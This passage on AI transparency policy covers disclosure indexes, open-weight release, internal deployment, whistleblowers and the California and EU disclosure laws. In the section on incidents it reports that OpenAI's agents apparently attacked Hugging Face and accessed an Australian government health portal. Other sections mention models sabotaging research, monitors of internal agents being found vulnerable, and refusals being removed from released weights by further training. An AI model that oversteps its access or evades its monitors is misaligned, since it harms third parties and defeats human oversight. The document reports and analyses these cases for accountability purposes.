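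Another of Meta's losses is more debatable. In 2024 it disclosed that it used 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2025 it disclosed that it used the newer H100 chips for a total of 7.38 million hours, but not how many chips it used. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression, but the total hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating how much computation went into the model. Meta clearly disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 2, but the 29-point fall also reflects new and stricter questions, and nobody has calculated how much each contributed.

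Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is even harder to interpret because the two scores describe different products. In 2024 the team scored Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and in 2025 it scored Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral did change what it made public about its flagship model, but it continued to publish the weights of Mistral 7B.

Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. It lost 37 points, including all 15 of its upstream points. Writing a report matters most in the upstream domain, where on 59% of the indicators the only companies to score in 2025 had written their own. Some of the facts, such as how the company organises its staff, are unlikely to be public unless someone asks for them. Mistral might have supplied a few of these had it taken part, and its refusal is itself a loss of transparency, but it didn't necessarily withdraw a fact for every point it lost.

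### Objections to the scoring

Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing which outsiders tested the model before release. For readers interested in severe risks, the total can be misleading. Writer scored about twice as high as OpenAI overall, but on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, OpenAI got seven and Writer got four. The team publishes the scores by topic along with every company's report, so readers can choose their own weights, though most press coverage repeats only the totals.

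A company can also earn points by disclosing bad practice. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of an original indicator that awards a point for disclosing the wages paid to people who prepare training data. A company that admitted paying very little would score higher on this indicator than one that paid generously but didn't disclose it. Wan and colleagues, like Turilli and Floridi, value transparency for the goals it serves. On that view the point is deserved, because workers and journalists who know the wage can put pressure on the company. But readers may take a high score as a sign of good conduct, which the index was not designed to measure.

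Since 2025, a company can sometimes earn a point without supplying the information. If it depends on a cloud provider for energy figures, it can earn the point by stating that it doesn't have them and naming the provider. It can generally also earn the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. The researchers introduced this rule partly because companies told them that they couldn't report what they didn't know. The rule seems fair to the companies and lets readers know whom to ask, but a company could get a full score on energy use without anyone having published a figure.

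EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open models, objected in 2023 that the index suited commercial products better than open projects. A research group whose model anyone can download may have no way to count its users and no customers to report on. Three open developers, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, were still among the four highest scorers in the first edition. In 2025 the team excluded non-profit and academic developers because it said their practices naturally differ from those of companies. This avoids an unfair comparison, but the index can no longer show how disclosure by non-profit projects compares with disclosure by companies.

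Perhaps the most serious objection is that the scores reward effort in reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. IBM formatted almost every answer like the sample answers the team had supplied. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort strongly affects the scores. To check how much of the gap might come from it, they looked at six indicators that depend on something anyone could find, such as a published change log or downloadable weights. On these, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others averaged 3.5. The gap was much smaller but didn't disappear, which suggests that the companies that wrote reports were also somewhat more transparent to begin with, though this is a rough check with only six indicators and 13 companies.

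The index is partly meant to reward effort, because facts that companies publish to earn points become public. In 2025, eight companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, some of them for the first time and in response to the index. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the White House they would secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Writing a report doesn't guarantee a good score, however. Anthropic didn't write one, though it responded at length to its draft scores, and it finished ahead of four companies that did.

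The Stanford centre and institute behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores. Readers can check IBM's score of 95 by reading the company's answers and the researchers' reasons for each point.

### Scorecards for newer models and for conduct

The 2025 edition covers models that were current in May of that year, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 among them. Their developers have since released several newer models, so o3's total score is a poor guide to what OpenAI now discloses. Free Systems' *Model Cards* covers more recent models. It turns developers' published model cards into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence for each model and find gaps in the reporting.

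In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the summer 2026 edition. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments.

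The same change could score quite differently on the two indexes. The Stanford team gives a point to a developer that discloses the level of risk it would consider unacceptable. Anthropic's narrower definition of its CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons could earn that point as easily as the older, broader one, because both were public. An evaluator who grades conduct can mark a company down for making its threshold harder to reach, but has to judge whether the change was justified, which is much harder than checking whether a threshold is public. The evaluator also needs to know what the company does, so a company that discloses very little is difficult to grade fairly.

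## How open release differs from transparency

An open release gives people a model they can use, but transparency depends on whether they can obtain and understand the information they need. People often confuse the two and call a model transparent because anyone can download it. DeepSeek's R1 has open weights, yet it scored slightly below OpenAI's closed o3 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

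In *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and other SoTA*, Sapkota, Raza and Karkee (2025) write that a developer achieves transparency by making its training data and code available. This leaves out whether the audience can understand them. The paper also shows how loosely people use the word "open". It sets out to distinguish open-source models from open-weight ones, but gives Meta's Llama as an example of open source and, shortly afterwards, as a prime example of open weights.

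### The parts of a release

A developer can release some parts of a model and keep others private. Besides the weights, these parts include the inference code, which runs the model on new inputs, and the training code, which prepares the data and adjusts the weights. The developer can release the training data, which is the text the model learned from, or only a data description, which explains where the text came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. Evaluation results show how the model performed in tests, and a licence sets the terms for using each part.

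*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, which leaves anyone who builds on them unsure of their rights. It also points out that weights are data, so licences written for software fit them badly.

### Where the main frameworks disagree

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges releases in six levels:

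- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
- Staged: the developer releases it gradually, as OpenAI did in 2019 with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months.
- Hosted: people use it through the developer's own interface.
- API: customers' software can send it requests, and sometimes adapt it, while it stays on the developer's servers.
- Downloadable: people can have the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
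- Fully open: every part is public, including the data.

Solaiman argues that more open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but makes its risks harder to control. Help Net Security reports that API access was the most common kind of release among the models Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025. The release levels don't quite form a single scale, because "staged" describes the timing of a release and the others describe its extent. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and is now downloadable.

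The Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes based on which of 17 components they include. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documents such as a model card and a data card. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data and copies of the weights saved during training. Every required component except the training data must have an open licence, or the release gets no class.

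This rule leads to a disagreement about BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built. Solaiman lists it among the most prominent fully open systems. White and colleagues don't count it as open, because its licence restricts how people may use it. Solaiman's classification is more useful to someone who wants to study BLOOM, but a company planning a product around it needs to know about the licence.

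The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that they get the weights, the complete code and "data information". This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the training data and list whatever is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, but the definition's text doesn't require the developer to supply the data.

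The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this choice with the example of medical AI, where privacy law may allow a developer to train on records but not to share them. It argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. However, it also says that developers must share any training data that is itself open, which goes further than the definition. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers approved labels that deal with the point more clearly. Their "Open Source AI" label requires the full training data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and a stricter label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", allows no exceptions.

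Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records it can't legally share. It publishes the weights, all the code and a thorough description of the records under open licences.

| Framework and label | What it requires for training data | The hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of release: fully open | The data itself | Only "downloadable" |
| Model Openness Framework: Class I | The data itself, under any licence or none | Class II at best |
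| 2024 definition: open-source AI | A detailed description, and a list of what others can obtain | Qualifies |
| 2026 ministers' labels: Open Source AI | The data itself, or a detailed description if sharing is impossible | Qualifies |

The disagreement is partly about purpose. The Open Source Initiative asks what people need to modify a system, and a good description of the data, along with working code, may well be enough for that. White and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to reproduce a model and check its developer's claims, which is very hard without the data itself.

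### What a researcher can do with Llama and with OLMo

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models part by part, places Llama 3.3 and OLMo 7B at opposite ends of its scale. According to the index, very little about Llama is open except the weights. The research institute Ai2 releases OLMo's data and code along with its weights.

A researcher with enough hardware can run Meta's model or OLMo without telling its developer what she is testing. She can train either one further, though Meta's licence puts some limits on how she uses the result. She can also record either model's activations and change them to see what happens. OLMo's extra openness helps only a little with these tasks, and its better documentation doesn't make its computation easier to interpret.

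OLMo's training data can help a researcher trace where a behaviour came from. Suppose OLMo and Llama both give the same wrong dose for a drug. With Llama, she may be able to find the features involved, but she can't check whether the mistake was in the training text. With OLMo, she can search the training data for the wrong dose and count how often it appears. Finding it wouldn't prove that those passages caused the answer. To test that, she would have to remove them and train the model again, which is expensive for a full-size model, though she might learn something from a smaller one. She can also check whether OLMo's training data contained the questions in a benchmark, while Llama's users have to rely on whatever Meta discloses.

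Marcus makes the same distinction in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*: people can adapt an open-weight model, but they can't rebuild it or investigate it as they like. A permissive licence doesn't solve this. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but Sapkota and colleagues note that it did not release the training data.

### How many notable releases meet the definition

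Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, using "open" to mean downloadable weights unless stated otherwise. It rated what developers provided as available, partial or gated, or unavailable. None of the sixteen came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires. Confusingly, Mozilla prints this result beside the ten criteria of the Initiative's older definition for software, which don't mention training data.

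RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied the G7 ministers' labels to the industry analyst's own sample of 68 models. Of these, 28 were closed, 20 had open weights, 20 had weights released under a restrictive licence, and none qualified as open source.

Both results depend on which models the reviewers considered important. RedMonk left out OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, which come with data and code, because they weren't competitive enough. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Marcus also counts Nvidia's Nemotron as truly open source. So developers can release everything, but those with the most popular models rarely do.

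According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), the definition "did not gain support", and measuring openness part by part is probably the better approach. That seems right for safety research, because a model can qualify as open source without releasing the training data a researcher needs.

### The case for releasing weights

Researchers can study released weights without the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut them off if it dislikes the results. When Neel Nanda replicated some of Anthropic's J-space findings, he used an open-weight model, as anyone without access to Claude's weights would have to. Outside researchers may also notice things a developer misses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they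 get less objective feedback on safety.

The other main argument is about power. Solaiman warns that if only a few rich companies can build and control these systems, those companies will also decide whose interests and values the systems serve. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that what matters now is who has the power to shape, audit and improve AI. Open models are good enough to be a real alternative. Mozilla estimates that they lag behind closed ones by a little over four months, measured by the length of task they can complete.

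Supporters of release also object to how people assess its dangers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that assessments should measure marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing tools such as web search. If a model explains how to write a phishing email, for example, the risk from releasing it depends on how much it improves on the templates criminals already have. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the studies they examined had not measured this difference.

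### The case against

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. After releasing the weights, it can publish a safer version, but the old one stays on other people's computers. Weights can also leak before a planned release. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

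Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so a user can choose not to run them. The model's own refusals are harder to avoid, but further training can weaken or remove them. Since the model runs on the user's hardware, the developer can't see what people do with it.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues accept that open release has brought large benefits. But they argue that some highly capable models may soon be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers should then seek the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access.

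Bostrom also doubts that spreading AI widely would make it safe by letting many systems keep one another in check. Openness makes the systems more likely to share a design, in which case they may also share its flaws. He adds that if a technology turns out to favour attack over defence, the chance that somebody will use it destructively grows with the number of independent groups that have it.

### How large is the marginal risk?

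Marginal risk seems the right test, but its result depends on the model. The 2024 paper assessed evidence about systems much weaker than today's. Anthropic says Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. If that is right, releasing its weights would make that help available to any such group willing to remove the safeguards, and it would be hard to argue that web search already provides as much.

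The test also has a weakness when people apply it to one release at a time. Once a developer has released a fairly dangerous model, a slightly more capable one adds little marginal risk, so a long series of releases could add a lot of risk without any of them failing the test. Regulators would therefore need to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest competing model.

Most public positions in 2026 do not settle what a developer should do with a model as capable as Mythos 5. The G7 ministers praise the economic benefits of openness and mention security and dual-use concerns, but leave the risks to future work. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as separate from its definition. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. On present evidence, the case for release is strong when a model adds little to what people can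 already do, and weak when its developer believes it would seriously help attackers.

### Which objections also apply to disclosure

Only open release raises the concerns that people could remove a model's safeguards and that its developer couldn't monitor how they use it. A system card or a list of data sources doesn't include a model that someone could run or fine-tune. Publishing these documents is also irreversible, but keeping an old evaluation report doesn't give a reader a working model.

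Bostrom's main objection also applies to some kinds of disclosure. He worries that if developers publish their algorithms and code, competitors will be so close that none can slow down without falling behind. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to build after the rest of a system is ready. A developer with a year's lead could take the time, but one with a month's lead would probably lose it to a less careful competitor. A detailed paper on training methods could narrow a lead in this way even if the weights stayed private. If a developer releases weights without the methods, rivals learn less about how to build the next model, but they get the product of an expensive training run.

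He doesn't extend this objection to everything a developer might disclose. He thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He considers openness about capabilities more mixed, because it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

A developer may have good reasons to keep its weights private and its training methods vague, but those reasons don't justify withholding the results of its safety tests.

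## Openness about safety decisions, internal use and incidents

Institutional transparency is the degree to which outsiders can learn how a developer makes decisions that affect safety, including who can stop a release, how staff use unreleased models, and what the company does after an accident. A developer could publish the results of every safety test without disclosing any of this. For example, a system card might report that a model did alarmingly well on a hacking test, but not who approved the release anyway or why.

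A company's transparency about safety decisions, internal use and incidents depends partly on how open it chooses to be, but employees, regulators and accident victims can also make it more transparent than it wants to be.

### Results, rules and timing

In 2006 David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting, developed a vocabulary for describing transparency. His later restatement, *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald, 2022), treats the difference between events and processes as central. Event transparency means reporting results, such as a company's profits. Process transparency means showing how the organisation works. Its procedural part covers the rules, and its operational part covers how people apply them in a particular case. British universities, for example, publish their rules for marking exams, but usually not how two examiners settled a disagreement over one script.

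Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 falls below its CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This conclusion is a result. The rules are in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Operational information would include the discussion that led to this conclusion and any objections Anthropic's staff raised.

Heald also distinguishes transparency in retrospect from transparency in real time. A company that reports once a year can answer questions about its accounts and then return to work, while a company under real-time transparency faces questions continuously. A system card issued at release is retrospective. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* addresses real-time visibility when it considers who should have live access to data centres under a possible agreement between the United States and China, and how soon outsiders should learn about training runs.

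Heald suspects that real-time transparency disrupts work more than retrospective transparency does and gives organisations more reason to manage appearances. Britain stopped requiring listed companies to publish quarterly reports after a review concluded that they encouraged short-term thinking. The case for real-time visibility is stronger in AI, at least for the most dangerous systems, because an agent could do serious harm within hours.

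Lastly, he distinguishes nominal transparency, which means complying with disclosure rules, from effective transparency, which requires an audience that can get, understand and use the information. Britain scores highly on international measures of fiscal transparency. Yet for more than 25 years, its Treasury maintained that it used public-private partnerships because they were good value. In May 2018, the chief executive of the Civil Service told a parliamentary committee that the main motive was to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet. An index that checks which documents a government publishes is unlikely to reveal such a motive.

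But more process transparency isn't always better. Heald discusses the political theorist Simone Chambers, who argues that juries, hiring committees and peace negotiators can benefit from deliberating in private, because people change their minds more easily when nobody is watching. The same is probably true of a developer's safety staff, and an engineer who expects her doubts to be made public may stop writing them down.

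### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. The signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

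Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A frontier safety framework is a public statement of how a developer will assess and limit severe risks, so it mostly provides procedural transparency. Its main value is that outsiders can compare a company's actions with its commitments, which they can do only if the framework is specific. The Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 arguably falls short of this because it has no published pass mark. Companies may change their approach, as Anthropic did in 2026, but they promised to publish their reasons.

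In paragraph VII of the commitments, companies promise to publish how they carry out the other commitments unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This test is fairly demanding because a company can't withhold information just by calling it proprietary, but must also weigh what the public would gain from it. Companies should still share anything too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

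Unfortunately, the company itself does the weighing and decides what is appropriate. The text sets no deadline for sharing information and no penalty for withholding it. There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give AISI the agreed access.

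### What to share before training begins

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, but the commitments don't specify what they should disclose at that stage. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes eight kinds of information that companies could share before a major training run, and considers whether each should go to the public or only to trusted actors such as governments.

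| Information | Main reason to share it | Public or confidential? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Testers and public services can prepare | To be weighed: rivals could change their own plans |
| Expected computation | Governments learn whether the model will pass a legal threshold | To be weighed: it gives clues about cost and performance |
| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data, for example, may point to dangerous abilities | To be weighed: companies guard their data and may fear copyright lawsuits |
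| Expected capabilities and risks | Governments can prepare for them | To be weighed: it gives clues about performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Training can produce surprises | Public, without details that would expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Governments can rule out secret training runs | To be weighed: details that would help attackers go only to trusted actors |
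| Security measures | Governments can judge the risk of theft and offer help | A public assurance, with details for trusted actors |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Outsiders can later check whether the company kept to its plan | Public: companies usually name their testers afterwards anyway |

Several of these items are more useful together because, as Belfield points out, the length of the training run, the computation, the amount of data and the expected capabilities should be roughly consistent. Suppose a company reports a 90-day run on a cluster that can sustain 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If the company had told the government to expect a tenth of that, officials would have good reason, even without seeing the model, to ask what the rest of the cluster's time was for.

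Belfield also argues that sharing this information would burden companies little, because they already have it. A company planning a huge training run knows when and where it will happen, and it should already have predicted the model's capabilities to keep its other promises.

For five of the eight items, though, Belfield concludes only that someone must weigh the costs against the benefits. The paper is more useful as an agenda for talks between companies and governments than as a set of rules. Its strongest recommendation is probably the one about testers. If a company states before training that an outside group will have eight weeks to test the model, and the system card later shows that the group had two, readers will know that something changed. Without the earlier statement, readers might assume that two weeks was the plan.

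### Four proposals from two people who disagree

In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo set out four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball was a policy analyst, and Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the month before.

They first propose that a developer tell the public when it observes a major new capability in a model, even if the model is still in development. The developer would not disclose how it achieved the capability. The US government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

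Ball and Kokotajlo also want developers to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Developers would also publish their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact the safety cases, and regulators would have no power to approve or reject them. Finally, Ball and Kokotajlo want legal protection for whistleblowers, with SB 1047's provisions as the starting point.

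People with very different expectations about AI can support these measures because none of them depends on a particular forecast. Ball and Kokotajlo note that some forecasters expect AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expect systems more capable than humans. Someone worried mainly about bad regulation has reason to want lawmakers to know what they are regulating, and someone worried mainly about catastrophe has reason to want a warning before a company builds something dangerous in secret. Neither goal requires accepting a licensing scheme or a ban. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* later described Ball and Kokotajlo as part of a growing coalition for transparency.

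The agreement might not hold once the details are worked out. Under the first proposal, the developer's own safety plan determines what counts as a major capability, so a developer that makes a threshold harder to reach also has less to announce. The announcements could also intensify the race that Bostrom worries about, since knowing that something is possible helps a rival even if it doesn't know how to do it. Withholding the company's name might not help much when only a handful of companies could have done it.

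### Models at work before their release

Ball and Kokotajlo's first proposal addresses a gap in most other disclosure. Developers generally publish a system card when they release a model, but their own staff may have been using it for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, predicts that developers will first use the most advanced future systems inside their own companies. It cites GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before release. A system card published at release is timely for customers, but it comes too late for the risks the company has already taken by using the model internally.

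Tying disclosure to release makes less sense for AI than for products such as cars and toys, where the danger is mainly to customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three reasons. Thieves could steal the weights of a model that the public has never heard of. Employees could misuse the model, and nobody outside would know they had it. The model itself might also pursue goals its developer didn't intend, for instance by sabotaging research. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before they let staff use a model widely.

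Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained to comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal system may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems on the company's servers.

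Outsiders have far less information about internal use than about released models. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Internal use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to know where to look but can't compel a company to provide it until they know where to look. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time.

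*AI Behind Closed Doors* discusses issuing the system card when internal use begins, rather than at release. This would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a company may keep changing an internal system with no release dates to separate the versions. A card that was accurate when issued could be out of date within weeks.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose regular reports on the models' capabilities, their use, the safeguards on them and the rules for staff. The reports would cover any model that does important work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Earlier definitions of internal deployment, including Apollo's, cover only systems available exclusively within the company, so they exclude a released model that also helps to build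 its successor.

Some of the proposed questions go well beyond a typical system card, such as how long models work without a person steering them, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether the company has tested if a model can fool its monitors, and how many employees have access. Developers would also report scores on a few tests of AI research ability whenever they made a major update to an internal model, and at least every 90 days.

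Charnock and colleagues don't want all the answers made public. A company might tell the public that its models generate training data, and tell a regulator or auditor which parts of the training process use that data and how much freedom the models have. It might also delay publishing facts that would reveal an upcoming release. They accept that some risks remain. For instance, if a company announced that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might hurry to do the same.

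Developers already disclose a little about how they use their models internally. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic has said that staff used Mythos Preview widely late in its development and that it made them four times as productive on average. Before releasing the model, Anthropic also published test results, including results showing a large increase in its hacking ability. These examples suggest that a company can discuss internal use without giving away its secrets. But companies have a commercial reason to announce that their models are useful, and a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the work.

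Similarly, a list of safeguards can be accurate and detailed but omit vulnerabilities the developer hasn't found. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and Charnock and colleagues report that he found several vulnerabilities Anthropic hadn't.

### What employees can reveal

Published reports contain what a company knows and is willing to say, but an employee may know that the company broke its own rules even if the reports don't mention it. Suppose a company's framework requires it to finish testing a model for dangerous capabilities before staff can use the model widely. The system card reports the test results accurately but gives no dates. An engineer who started using the model two weeks before the tests ended could reveal a breach that readers couldn't detect from the system card.

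Employees can also reveal what Heald would call the operational side of a decision, such as an objection that managers overruled or a deadline that cut testing short. They may also know the motive for a decision. They don't need the company to approve their text, as outside evaluators often do. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, evaluators such as METR currently have to justify each piece of information about a company before publishing it.

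METR treats whistleblower protection as part of transparency. A published policy gives the public little assurance if people would lose their jobs for reporting a breach. Anthropic has proposed that companies describe in their frameworks how employees can raise concerns and how the company protects them from retaliation. These descriptions are useful, but they are still the company's own account of its process.

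Kokotajlo's experience shows how a company can discourage employees from speaking. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. No safety report would have mentioned these agreements, but they affected how far outsiders could take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no concerns.

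Whistleblowers are an unreliable source. They see only part of a large company, can be mistaken or resentful, and may have to leave out the technical details that would prove their case. Nobody can count on one coming forward, either. Their accounts are most valuable when they are specific enough to check against the company's records.

### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's handling of two incidents in 2026 is a practical test of institutional transparency. The first was an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR published the results of a brief independent investigation.

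The victim told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. In Hayes and colleagues' terms, some of the most important information was at first not available even to the developer. This is worrying for internal deployment, because if an agent damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there would be no outside victim to report it.

Another 37 days passed between OpenAI's finding and the two reports. Some delay was reasonable, since a hasty account could have been wrong or exposed weaknesses that other attackers could use. Because METR was involved, the public also didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's version. Both reports are retrospective and mainly help outsiders understand the event. To judge OpenAI as an institution, outsiders would also want to know who approved the work that led to the attack, what the company's rules required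 and when senior managers found out.

The other incident, in June, involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government about it on 10 September, at least 72 days later. Telling a government is a narrower disclosure than publishing a report, but it may be more urgent because officials can secure the portal and look for harm to patients. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass argue for reporting safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, each of which can use it differently.

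The Seoul commitments are little help here. They set no deadline for reporting an incident, though some laws now do. They also define a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for OpenAI is the United States. Australia would therefore have to count as one of the other "trusted actors", and the company decides whether it does.

How to judge the delay depends mostly on when OpenAI first learned of the access. If it knew in June, it kept the information from the affected government for more than two months, but if it found out only in September, it reported promptly and the failure was in its monitoring.

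## What laws require frontier developers to disclose

A developer that publishes safety information voluntarily can stop, as Meta did with some of its documentation for Llama 4. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require certain disclosures, mainly model documentation and information about how companies manage risk.

### Anthropic's case for disclosure first

The American laws closely resemble the proposal in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which would cover only the largest developers. Its example thresholds are about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in spending on research and development or capital investment.

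Each of these companies would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, including weapons of mass destruction and harm from misaligned models acting autonomously. It would certify that it was following the framework and publish a system card whenever it released a model. It could redact sensitive details but would break the law if it lied about its compliance. Anthropic reasoned that existing laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, so making such lies illegal would also protect employees who exposed them.

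Anthropic preferred disclosure to prescribed safety standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months, while agreeing on standards could take years. In the meantime, published frameworks and system cards would give lawmakers evidence about whether to regulate further, and a legal duty to publish would stop companies from withdrawing them.

The argument that test methods become outdated is a good reason not to write a particular weapons test into law, but a weaker reason to leave out requirements that don't depend on the method, such as having someone other than the developer check the results. Anthropic also had little to lose, since it already published a framework and system cards.

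### California: SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A cluster that sustains 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

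Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, and the civil penalties apply only to them.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security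 of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

The company must also comply with its framework, which is probably the law's most important provision because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But because companies write their own frameworks, the law also gives them some reason to keep them vague. California could penalise a developer for breaking a promise to finish its tests before staff used a model widely, but it would struggle to penalise one that had promised only to consider testing.

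A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's narrower definition of CB-2 would presumably count as material, but the law sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report has to cover only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card. Since the law requires only summaries, a card could probably comply without giving the human baseline or pass mark that a reader would need to check a claim about weapons.

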